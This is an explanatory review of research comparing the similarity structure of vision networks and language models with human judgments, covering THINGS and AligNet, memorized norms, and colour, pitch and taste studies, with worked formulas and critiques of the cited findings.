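CLIP and similar models learn from photographs paired with captions. Training moves each photograph's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Photographs with similar captions therefore end up close together even if they look quite different. For example, a penguin on ice might end up near a robin on a branch if both captions mention a bird. The geometry thus reflects what people choose to mention in captions and which words they use.

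Text contains a lot of information about people's similarity judgments. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) cites earlier work in which written descriptions of pictures predicted those judgments more accurately than pretrained vision networks did.

In 2023, it was unclear whether better vision networks would automatically become more human-like. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, published that year, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested a large collection of networks on the THINGS odd-one-out choices and two sets of picture arrangements. A network's ImageNet accuracy barely predicted its odd-one-out accuracy (a correlation of 0.099). Among ImageNet networks, architecture and the number of parameters had essentially no effect.

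The training objective mattered much more. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives had quite different scores. Among networks that learned without labels, those with the highest scores had learned both to match altered versions of the same photograph and to tell different photographs apart.

Training data mattered too. After a fitted comparison, the networks trained on captions, and one trained on about three billion labeled images, reached 60% to 61.5%, ahead of all those trained on ImageNet. But caption datasets of 400 million to 6.6 billion images gave similar results, so Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap to the 67% ceiling. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about captions by testing how well 86 networks predicted the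 way people generalize from a few pictures. The best networks had often learned from images and text together, although training set size also mattered.

None of this shows that the captions were responsible, because networks trained on captions usually also saw more varied images. DINOv2, by contrast, learned from a large image collection without captions. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, it matched 51.2% of the THINGS choices, while SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, matched 43.2%. With a fitted comparison, DINOv2 matched 60.5% and SigLIP 61.5%. Captions are evidently not necessary for a good match. To measure their contribution, researchers could train the same network on the same photographs with and without captions, or with category names removed from the captions.

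Language models don't allow such a comparison because text is their main source of information about the world. Researchers can instead look at relations that people perceive but rarely write about, such as fine differences between colors.

Networks and people might also agree because they solve similar problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that networks trained without human labels could predict people's perceptual judgments well, and that networks better at classifying and detecting objects also predicted these judgments better. People compared small patches of an image with distorted versions of them, which depends on what the patches look like. Comparing a lion with a banjo depends much more on knowing what they are. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the correlation of 0.099. It also makes human labels and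 captions a less likely explanation for a match on distorted patches than for a match on THINGS.

### Published ratings and norms

A language model's training data may include the human ratings that researchers later use to test it, because psychologists publish the ratings they collect and developers collect training text from the web. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), for example, tests models on two sets of ratings that have been public for years. The Glasgow norms rate 5,553 English words on properties such as familiarity and concreteness, and the Lancaster norms rate how strongly words relate to senses such as touch and smell.

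Memorized ratings are a more serious problem for prompted answers than for comparisons of activations. A model could give the published concreteness rating for "table" even if its activations didn't separate concrete words from abstract ones.

The clearest evidence of memorization comes from questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could accurately recall the questions, score the answers, and choose answers to reach a given score. A short questionnaire that appears on many websites is easier to memorize than a table of several thousand ratings, and the 4.7 million THINGS choices would be harder still. This shows that memorization is a real risk, but the study did not measure how much it has raised any score for similarity.

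*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching a model's training data for the norms when its developers have released the data, and testing the model on new words with new ratings if the norms are found. With commercial models, researchers can use ratings that are very unlikely to have been in the training data, or methods that detect whether a model saw a particular text. Suppose a model correlates at 0.85 with published ratings and at 0.70 with new ratings of similar words. If people agree with each other equally well on both sets, memorization is a likely reason for the difference.

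### Feedback training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce answers more like the preferred ones. Both the examples and the preferences can favor human categories. For instance, raters will probably prefer a list of birds that leaves out bats to one that includes them. E and colleagues used human similarity judgments more directly, by training Qwen3-VL on people's odd-one-out choices.

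The October 2025 study by Studdiford and colleagues gives the best evidence on which properties of a language model contribute to its match with human similarity judgments. They recorded the properties of 77 models and used a regression to estimate each property's contribution with the others held constant.

| Property of the model | Relation to the match on its own | Coefficient with other properties held constant |
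|---|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | better match (*t* = 5.11) | 0.13 |
| Width of the hidden layers | *r* = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | *r* = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Longest text it can process | *r* = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads per layer | *r* = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Number of parameters | *r* = 0.45 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | *r* = 0.33 | not significant |
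| Trained on images as well as text | no clear difference | −0.102 |

Larger models matched people better, but size didn't help predict the match once the other properties were known. Instruction training was the strongest predictor, and it again strongly predicted the match when Studdiford and colleagues repeated the study with 213 emotion words. The negative coefficient for images is based on only a few models, none of which was given pictures in this test.

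A few developers have released copies of their models from different stages of training, so researchers can compare the stages. In these models, supervised fine-tuning and preference training both improved the match with human similarity judgments. A further stage, in which a program checks whether answers are correct, had less effect. This is consistent with the improvement coming from human examples and preferences. But the researchers had few such models to compare, and the third stage typically uses problems in areas such as mathematics, which have little to do with judging how similar two things are.

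The table also doesn't show what is in the training text, which matters most for inheritance. Developers rarely document this, so the researchers couldn't test whether some kinds of human writing contribute more than others.

### Test items that have names

The choice of test items can raise a network's score without changing the network. The objects in THINGS were chosen partly because they have English names, and objects of this kind also have the most labels and captions. Such a test is less likely to include a puddle's edge, a half-melted candle or the texture of bark, though these are just as much a part of the world.

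Even among things with names, how closely networks match people depends on which things researchers choose. Studdiford and colleagues found that language models matched people's judgments more closely for concrete words and typical members of a category, and less closely for words with several meanings. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, vision networks matched people well on animals and food but poorly on sports equipment and objects related to royalty.

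The overlap is greatest when the training labels and the test items come from the same taxonomy. For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into 717 broader WordNet categories and drew photographs evenly from them, so that ImageNet's many dog breeds wouldn't dominate the test. This was a sensible way to balance the test, but it means that training on ImageNet labels already covers the boundaries in the class-boundary triplets.

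Their comparison with Ecoset suggests that this matters. Ecoset is another image collection, with 565 categories that its makers chose to reflect human experience. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained or obtained ImageNet and Ecoset versions of four kinds of network, and concluded that the Ecoset versions matched people less well in most settings. But in their scores, each collection led in six of the twelve comparisons. ImageNet led in three of the four class-boundary comparisons, once by 91.9% to 63.9%, and Ecoset led in three of the four coarse ones.

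Researchers could test how much a score depends on names by choosing items without using names, such as Shepard and Cermak's outlines, which came from a formula. If a network's match with people dropped sharply on shapes like these, its success on THINGS would seem to depend on the categories people have named.

### AligNet

In AligNet, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues deliberately put human similarity structure into networks. When they trained a network directly on the THINGS choices, it overfitted the 1,854 photographs and usually got worse at learning new categories, so they used a three-step process instead.

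**Fitting a teacher.** They started with a large version of SigLIP that describes each photograph with a vector **x** of 1,152 numbers, and learned a transformation

**x**′ = **Wx** + **b**

where **W** is a table of about 1.3 million weights and **b** is a list of 1,152 numbers. They chose both so that similarities between the new vectors would predict people's THINGS choices. Instead of using only the option each person picked, they estimated how likely people were to choose each one, so the teacher also learned which choices were hard. A penalty kept **W** close to a simple rescaling, which helped to preserve the network's fine distinctions. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. So far, this is a fitted comparison like those in earlier studies, with the human structure in the added weights.

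**Generating triplets.** The researchers then applied the teacher to about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and sorted them into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's probability for each possible pair instead of collecting human judgments.

**Training students.** Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and the student gives *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the student's penalty is

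*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*q*₃)

Suppose the teacher gives 0.55 to the pair of dog and salmon, 0.33 to salmon and canoe, and 0.12 to dog and canoe. A student that relies too heavily on the water in the background might give the same pairs 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Its penalty is about 0.21, and would fall to 0 if it matched the teacher's values exactly. Training changes the student's connections, so a researcher can later test the student without fitting anything.

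### What the students gained

The students' accuracy on THINGS rose from between 35% and 51% to between 59% and 63%. The THINGS choices had shaped the teacher, so Levels is a better test, with different photographs and different people. To find out how much the human choices contributed, Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained students on a teacher that they had not fitted to THINGS. These are the results for coarse triplets:

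| Student | Before training | After copying the unfitted teacher | After copying the fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of ViT-B's improvement came without the THINGS choices. But SigLIP had learned from captions, so even the unfitted teacher could pass on human structure. Copying the unfitted teacher made DINOv2's match worse, and only the fitted teacher improved it. All the students did better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2025, which scored 61.3%.

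The students also exceeded 61.9%, the researchers' figure for agreement between people. The human figure compares one person's answers with the majority of four others, while the networks' scores compare their answers with the majority of all five people. Individuals often depart from the majority, so a network that predicts the typical answer can beat the average person without understanding human categories better than people do.

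The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On coarse triplets, the original networks' uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with how long people took to answer. After AligNet training, the correlation was about 0.5.

AligNet also improved performance on practical tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave networks one labeled photograph of each category, such as a species of bird or flower, in a new dataset and tested whether they could classify the rest. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The networks also did better on BREEDS, where a network might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles as dogs.

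The Max Planck Society (2025), in *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, described these results as an improvement of up to 93.5% in agreement with people, with no loss of performance. The 93.5% figure is for a network whose agreement rose from 35.5%, barely above chance, to 68.6%. The claim of no loss is too strong, since eight of the 40 comparisons showed no improvement and the SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognizing blurry or noisy photographs and artistic images.

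### Do the gains show that human structure tracks the world?

If adding human similarity structure makes a network better at recognizing things, that would not by itself show that human similarities follow the real divisions among those things, because people also supplied the answers to these tests. In BREEDS, a network that places all dogs together has an advantage because the test's makers decided that "dog" was the right category. Dogs do share an ancestry, but the test also includes many artificial objects, whose categories depend on human purposes. ImageNet-A has a similar limitation, because its correct answers are ImageNet's human categories.

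Bird and flower species are better evidence because biologists can check species classifications against anatomy and DNA, and nobody in the THINGS experiment judged how similar two species of warbler were. If the human choices had been arbitrary, they would be unlikely to help a network tell species apart.

But most of the improvement on these tasks didn't come from the human choices. When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared students of the fitted and unfitted teachers on learning from a single example, the differences were much smaller than the overall gain from AligNet. The fitted teacher's students still did better in 80 of 110 comparisons.

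A network trained from scratch on the AligNet triplets did almost as well as the other students on THINGS and on most of BREEDS. But with one example per category, it reached only about 27% on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. The triplet-trained network seems to have learned broad human categories very well, but much less of the detail needed to tell similar things apart.

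A more direct test would have students of both teachers predict a quantity measured with instruments, such as the body mass of an animal in a photograph or the genetic distance between two species. If the fitted teacher's students did better, the advantage couldn't come from human category labels in the test.

### When inheritance matters

Inherited structure undermines the claim that a network discovered human-like similarities independently, but not the claim that it now has them. Similarly, a witness who heard a story from another witness adds no evidence for it, even though both now believe it.

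After AligNet training, ViT-B represents a lizard as more like other animals than like plants of a similar color or texture, which it did not do before. This change affects how the model generalizes, and where the structure came from doesn't matter to someone who wants a network to sort pictures as people do.

Before AligNet training, the students' geometries differed considerably. Afterward, they were much more like each other and more like people's. Someone who tested only the finished networks might conclude that different training methods lead to the same natural way of organizing objects, when all the networks had copied one teacher. In ordinary networks, shared labels, captions and web text could produce a weaker version of the same effect, and nobody has a complete record of what those networks copied.

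Memorized norms are a more harmful inheritance because they can undermine both claims. A model that reproduces memorized ratings may have no corresponding structure for words outside the published list, so even the claim that it has human-like similarities must be tested on new items. Levels provided such a test for AligNet with new photographs, although their categories still came from WordNet.

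## Colour, pitch and taste, where people's similarities differ from physical ones

Lights and musical tones are a simpler case than the photographs in Levels, which show objects whose categories people had to define. An instrument can measure a light or a tone without using any category, so researchers can build a physical reference and a human reference for the same lights or tones and see which one a network matches. The test is informative because the two references often differ.

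### Different light, same color

A light's spectrum is the amount of power it has at each wavelength. The eye reduces this to three numbers, the responses of three kinds of cone cell, one most sensitive to long wavelengths, one to medium and one to short. Two lights with different spectra look identical if they produce the same three responses.

Suppose a pure yellow light produces a response of 1.0 in the long-wavelength cones and 0.7 in the medium-wavelength cones. A green light produces 0.5 and 0.6, and a red light produces 0.5 and 0.1. The short-wavelength cones hardly respond to any of them. The green and red lights together produce 1.0 and 0.7, so the mixture looks exactly like the yellow light although it contains no yellow wavelengths. Phone screens show yellow this way.

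The yellow light and the mixture that matches it are far apart in a physical reference that compares spectra, but their dissimilarity in a human reference is zero. An ordinary camera also records only three numbers at each point, because it is designed for human viewers. A vision network trained on photographs therefore gets little of the information needed to tell such lights apart, so some of its agreement with people about colour comes from the camera.

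### Five lights on a hue circle

Lights of a single wavelength can be ordered along a line, from violet at about 400 nanometers (nm) to red at about 700, but people's similarity judgments arrange hues in a circle. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the line but look rather alike, and purples, which no single wavelength can produce, fill the gap between them. The standard example is Gösta Ekman's 1954 set of similarity judgments of 14 colors between 434 and 674 nm.

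Suppose people's judgments space five lights, at 450, 500, 550, 600 and 650 nm, equally around the hue circle. Real hues are not so evenly spaced, but equal spacing keeps the arithmetic simple. The distance between two lights is the number of steps between them by the shorter route, which is always 1 or 2. A network that reproduces the circle exactly has the same distances.

| Pair (nm) | Difference in wavelength (nm) | Steps on the circle, for people and the network |
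|---|---|---|
| 450–500 | 50 | 1 |
| 450–550 | 100 | 2 |
| 450–600 | 150 | 2 |
| 450–650 | 200 | 1 |
| 500–550 | 50 | 1 |
| 500–600 | 100 | 2 |
| 500–650 | 150 | 2 |
| 550–600 | 50 | 1 |
| 550–650 | 100 | 2 |
| 600–650 | 50 | 1 |

The network's correlation with people is 1.0, and its Pearson correlation with wavelength is 0.40. The wavelength differences average 100 nm, and the network's distances average 1.5 steps. After these averages are subtracted, the products of the paired values sum to 100, the squared wavelength values sum to 25,000, and the squared step values sum to 2.5. The correlation with wavelength is therefore 100/√(25,000 × 2.5) = 0.40.

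Most of the disagreement comes from the lights at 450 and 650 nm, which are farthest apart in wavelength but neighbors on the circle. Without that pair, the correlation would be 0.89. A network that represented wavelength perfectly would correlate 1.0 with wavelength and 0.40 with people's judgments.

The physical reference could instead be based on the lights' power at each wavelength, rather than the difference between their wavelengths. All five lights would then be equally different from one another, because no two share a wavelength.

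### How CIELAB depends on people

Researchers who test networks on colour usually use CIELAB rather than wavelengths. CIELAB is a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) recommended in 1976. It gives each colour three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for its position between green and red, and b* for its position between blue and yellow. Both steps in its construction depend on human judgments, although it looks like a physical scale.

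The CIELAB colour space is based on colour-matching experiments. In the 1920s William Wright and John Guild had a total of 17 observers adjust a mixture of three coloured lights until it matched a test light. The CIE turned the average settings into a "standard observer", a table that converts any spectrum into three numbers, X, Y and Z. Lights that share all three numbers have a CIELAB distance of zero and should look the same to an average person.

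The second step adjusts the spacing, because equal steps in X, Y and Z don't look equal. Except for very dark colors, the formulas are:

L* = 116(Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16

a* = 500[(X/Xₙ)^(1/3) − (Y/Yₙ)^(1/3)]

b* = 200[(Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − (Z/Zₙ)^(1/3)]

Here Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the values for white. L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. A gray surface that reflects 20% as much light as a white one has an L* of about 52, and it looks roughly halfway between black and white. The formulas use cube roots so that distances in the space approximate the differences people see.

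Later formulas, such as CIEDE2000, fit people's judgments of small colour differences more closely. *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026) compares four such formulas with a new model.

CIELAB is therefore a human reference, though it is easy to mistake for a physical one. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026), for example, calls it "physical color geometry". A network that matches CIELAB matches average human colour vision under standard viewing conditions, but this doesn't show that it represents any of the information about light that human eyes discard.

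### Color words in language models

A few years ago, it was unclear whether a model trained only on text would have anything like this structure. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested three language models, including Google's BERT, on 18 common English color terms. In an earlier study, 51 people had named 330 color chips. Abdou and colleagues located each term in CIELAB by averaging the coordinates of the chips that people had given that name. They then put the terms into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged each model's activations for each term.

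The researchers compared the two sets of similarities with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For every two pairs of colours, it checks whether both sets rank the same pair as more alike, then subtracts the share of disagreements from the share of agreements. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means about 62% agreement and 38% disagreement if there are no ties. The resemblance was weak but real, since the correlations were no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. The much simpler fastText scored 0.23, almost as high as BERT.

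Abdou and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict each chip's CIELAB coordinates from its vector. BERT scored as high as 0.76, where the score is the share of variance explained minus the share explained after shuffling the chips' coordinates. But this is weak evidence about BERT, because the vectors also reflected how people named the chips. The researchers made each chip's vector by averaging the vectors of the names people had used for it, so a chip that half the people called blue and half called green got a vector midway between the two terms.

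Even if each term had a random vector, the regression could learn where the terms belong in CIELAB and place each chip between them. This may be why vectors based on simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't rule this out, because it also separates the chips from their names.

In October 2026 Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used CIELAB to test larger models in several languages. Their items were people's descriptions of colors, such as "dark green" and the more fanciful "garden's darkest night". Their score, centered kernel alignment, compares two whole tables of similarities. It is 1 when the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages for samples of 122 English descriptions:

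| Model | Highest score | Layer with the highest score | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | about 4 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

Loyola and colleagues report that the match is strongest in early to intermediate layers and weaker toward the output. They suggest that the later layers retain less perceptual similarity because it doesn't help much in predicting the next word.

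In three of the five models, however, the highest score is at layer 0, which holds the vectors for words and parts of words before the model has combined them. At that layer, the vector for a description is the average of the vectors for its parts. "Dark green" and "light green" get similar vectors because both contain "green", and the colours they describe are also similar. Some of the match could come from shared words, even if the model doesn't represent green as closer to blue than to red.

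This explanation also fits the results for four of the models, where descriptions with a basic colour term such as "green" had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.40, while those without one, such as "dull teal", scored below 0.10. Replacing every word's vector with a random one would show how much of the match shared words alone can produce.

A model can encode information about color even when the match in overall geometry is weak. A simple classifier trained on the activations of Mistral's sixth layer distinguished warm colors from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

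Loyola and colleagues also compared the models' similarities for the same colors described in different languages. These matched fairly well at layer 0, with average scores from 0.56 to 0.71, but less well at the last layer, where the averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.56. They conclude that models learn a geometry that is partly shared across languages but only weakly tied to perception, and add that the shared structure may reflect language and not necessarily the world. Comparison with CIELAB can support the claim about perception, but it can't test whether the models match the physical world, because even a network that represented wavelength perfectly would match the hue circle poorly.

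### Color in vision networks

Igali and Shamoi compared eleven vision networks with a second human reference, called COLIBRI, which its makers based on a color-naming survey of 2,496 people. It describes a color by how far it belongs to each of 86 overlapping categories, so one color can be partly gray and partly dark red. Since colors in the same category also tend to be close in CIELAB, Igali and Shamoi used a partial correlation to estimate how much agreement remained after allowing for CIELAB:

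(*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃)/√[(1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)]

Here *r*₁ is the network's correlation with COLIBRI, *r*₂ is its correlation with CIELAB, and *r*₃ is the correlation between COLIBRI and CIELAB. If these were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.25/0.62, or about 0.40.

Masked autoencoders, which learn without labels or captions by filling in missing parts of images, scored highest. The larger of the two tested had a correlation of 0.67 with COLIBRI, and a partial correlation of 0.47 after controlling for CIELAB. OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, dropped from 0.44 to −0.03, so CIELAB could explain its agreement with the naming categories.

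A network can thus learn human color categories without captions. But COLIBRI calculates a color's categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which are computed from the image's red, green and blue values. A network trained to reconstruct pixels might match COLIBRI because it preserves those values. The analysis accounted for CIELAB distances but not for distances between the red, green and blue values.

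The choice of human reference can also change which network seems to match people best. Igali and Shamoi cite Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks, in which CLIP came closest to people's colour similarity judgments.

### Six kinds of sensation

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) compared language models' similarity judgments with people's. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of items from 0 to 1, and averaged ten ratings for each pair. The table shows the highest Pearson correlation with human data for each kind of item.

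| Items | How the prompt described them | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pitches | frequency in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| 8 loudness levels | decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| 14 colors | hex codes | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| 16 consonants | phonetic symbols | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| 10 tastes | words | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| 12 instruments' timbres | names | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The three highest correlations are for items that the prompt described with numbers (a hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour). The three lowest are for items described with names or symbols. A model could do well on loudness just by subtracting one decibel value from the other. People's judgments probably follow the difference in decibels closely over such a small range, so the loudness test can't distinguish agreement with people from agreement with the physical scale.

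Memorization is another possible explanation, because four of the six human datasets had been available for years. But the pitch and consonant data were new, and pitch had the highest correlation. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples, but these were a tiny share of the ratings to be predicted.

Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performed as well as people on pitch and consonants. GPT-4's judgments correlated with the average human ratings at 0.92 for pitch and 0.57 for consonants, while the averages of two halves of the raters correlated with each other at 0.90 and 0.46. For consonants, the conclusion is too generous to GPT-4, because the average of all the raters is less noisy than the average of half of them and so is easier to match. If 0.46 is the plain correlation between halves, a standard correction puts the reliability of the full average at 2 × 0.46/1.46,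 or 0.63. A perfect model could then reach √0.63, or about 0.79, well above GPT-4's score. For pitch, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.97, so GPT-4's score is close to the best possible.

GPT-4's training on images as well as text doesn't seem to explain its success with color. Its advantage over the average of the other two models was 0.15 for color, about the same as for pitch and taste, which pictures don't show. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) later asked models how strongly words evoke each sense. GPT-4o, which handles sound as well as images, was no better grounded than GPT-4.

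The language of the prompt affected how GPT-4 categorised colours. Marjieh and colleagues had people and models choose names for the same 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). Russian speakers preferred *siniy* for 29 of the colours and *goluboy* for 26, while GPT-4 preferred *siniy* for 18 and *goluboy* for 33. GPT-4 received the same hex codes in both languages but grouped them differently, so its categories depended on more than the physical description.

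### Octaves and the pitch helix

The pitch results are more informative than the loudness results, because simple subtraction would not reproduce them. People usually judge two tones as less alike the farther apart they are, except at the octave (12 semitones), where one tone has twice the frequency of the other. Western listeners tend to hear such tones as versions of the same note. In both the human and the model ratings, similarity fell with distance and then rose sharply at the octave.

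A line can't represent this, but a helix can. Moving up the helix raises the pitch, and each full turn brings it back to a point directly above the same note an octave lower. If the helix has a radius of 1 and rises by 1 per octave, the straight-line distance between two tones *n* semitones apart is

√[(2 sin(π*n*/12))² + (*n*/12)²]

Middle C has a frequency of about 262 hertz, the F sharp above it 370 and the next C 523. Middle C is much closer in frequency to the F sharp (108 hertz away) than to the next C (261 hertz away). On the helix, however, middle C is 2.06 from the F sharp, six semitones away, but only 1 from the next C. This particular helix exaggerates the effect of the octave, but Marjieh and colleagues also got a helix with one turn per octave when they applied multidimensional scaling to GPT-3's ratings.

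The octave effect can't be explained by differences in frequency, but it may still reflect another physical property of the tones. Each tone in the human experiment had ten components, at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency. Half of middle C's components are also in the C above it, but none exactly matches a component of the F sharp between them. A physical measure of similarity based on shared components would therefore show an octave effect too.

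The models received only one frequency for each tone. They could have learned from text that notes an octave apart have the same name and sound alike, or that a frequency ratio of 2 to 1 matters in music. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, although a model's explanation may not describe how it produced the rating.

### Tastes and molecules

Taste has no simple physical scale like wavelength or frequency, and chemical structure predicts it poorly. Sugar and many artificial sweeteners taste alike although their molecules are very different. A reference computed from molecular structure would put them far apart, much as one computed from spectra would separate yellow light from a mixture of green and red light that looks the same.

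The human taste data in Marjieh and colleagues' comparison came from confusions, not from similarity ratings. People tasted ten substances, including salt, a salt substitute, sugar and an artificial sweetener, and tried to identify them. If *p*ₓᵧ is the share of times that people mistook *x* for *y*, the similarity is

√(*p*ₓᵧ*p*ᵧₓ/(*p*ₓₓ*p*ᵧᵧ))

Suppose people tasting sugar call it "sugar" 60% of the time and "sweetener" 30%, while people tasting sweetener call it "sweetener" 70% of the time and "sugar" 20%. The similarity is √((0.3 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.7)), or 0.38. The language models received only names, such as "sugar" and "artificial sweetener", and had to predict how hard the tastes were to tell apart. A correlation of 0.54 suggests that text carries some of this information.

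### Matching colors without labels

Correlating two dissimilarity matrices for colors requires knowing which row of each stands for which color. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models without using that information. The human data were dissimilarity ratings for 93 colors from 426 people with typical color vision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colors from hex codes, without any human ratings as examples.

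An algorithm then had to work out which colors corresponded, using only the dissimilarities. It looked for the pairing that made this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

*D*ᵢⱼ is people's dissimilarity between colors *i* and *j*, *D*′ₖₗ is the model's dissimilarity between colors *k* and *l*, and Γᵢₖ measures how strongly the algorithm pairs *i* with *k*. The sum is small if any two colors are about as dissimilar for people as their paired colors are for the model. The researchers checked how many colors were paired correctly only after the algorithm had finished. Random pairing would get about 1% right.

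| Compared with people | Spearman correlation | Colors paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 and CIELAB correlate about equally well with people's similarity judgments, but the algorithm paired colours far more accurately between people and GPT-4 than between people and CIELAB. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 captures the fine structure of human colour similarity and doesn't simply calculate distances in one of the two colour spaces.

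A high matching rate is strong evidence of detailed agreement, but a low one is harder to interpret. If a network reproduces the circle of five lights exactly, its correlation with people is 1.0. But the circle can be rotated or flipped into ten positions that fit equally well, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between them. On average, one light in five is matched to its correct partner, which is no better than chance. The method works for the 93 colours only because their similarities are uneven enough to give each colour a distinctive position.

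CIELAB's low rate may also come partly from its scale. People's ratings stop increasing once two colors look completely different, while CIELAB distances can keep growing. Abdou and colleagues allowed for this by converting a distance *d* into a similarity of exp(−0.001*d*²), which gives 0.08 for a distance of 50 and almost 0 for 100. This difference in scale does not affect a rank correlation, but Kawakita and colleagues' algorithm compares the sizes of the dissimilarities. GPT-4 had an advantage because its prompt specified the same 0-to-7 scale as people's instructions. Converting the CIELAB distances in the same way as Abdou and colleagues before the matching would show how much of CIELAB's failure comes from the scale.

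Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. The algorithm correctly paired only 7.5% of the colours between this group and people with typical vision. By this measure, GPT-4 is much closer to people with typical colour vision than colour-blind people are. However, GPT-4's judgments were prompted, and the researchers could not examine its activations.

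### Color similarity without sight

People blind from birth learn about colors largely from what others say. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, asked three groups of 16 students to rank all 36 pairs of nine color names by similarity. One group had been blind from birth or early infancy, another had lost their sight at about 15 on average, and the third was sighted. Marmor used multidimensional scaling to make a two-dimensional map for each group.

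| Group | Variation explained by the group's map | People for whom it explained more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 16 of 16 |
| Blind from about 15 | 72% | 15 of 16 |
| Blind from birth | 44% | 7 of 16 |

The maps for all three groups showed a circle of colours in roughly the order of the spectrum. The map for the group blind from birth differed from the others only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. But people in that group differed from one another much more than people in the other groups did. The group's map explained 83% of the variation in one person's rankings and 8% in another's.

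Five of the students blind from birth said they had used the spectrum or a color wheel. Ten said they had not, and their map was also a circle, so remembering the order of the rainbow from school may not explain the result. Most described learning about colors from conversations, for example about rubies and sunsets or about which clothes go together. The instructions may have helped, since they told everyone to treat colors as similar if they blend into each other.

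In an earlier experiment by Shepard and Lynn Cooper, six people blind from birth divided the same nine names into warm and cool colours, with almost no trace of a circle. Their full report, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), found that all the totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

Color-blind people in the same study produced the full color circle when they ranked color names, but the circle collapsed along the red-green dimension when they ranked the colors themselves. The same people therefore provided different human references depending on whether they saw the colors or only their names. A language model that reproduces the circle from names could have learned it in the same way, from descriptions by people who can tell red from green.

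More recent studies also find that language carries a good deal of information about colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes research by Judy Kim and colleagues, who studied 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people and found that the blind participants had a rich understanding of colour. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) investigates where associations such as red with hot and blue with cold come from. Word vectors computed from text predicted the associations of both blind and sighted people, and vectors from fiction predicted them best.

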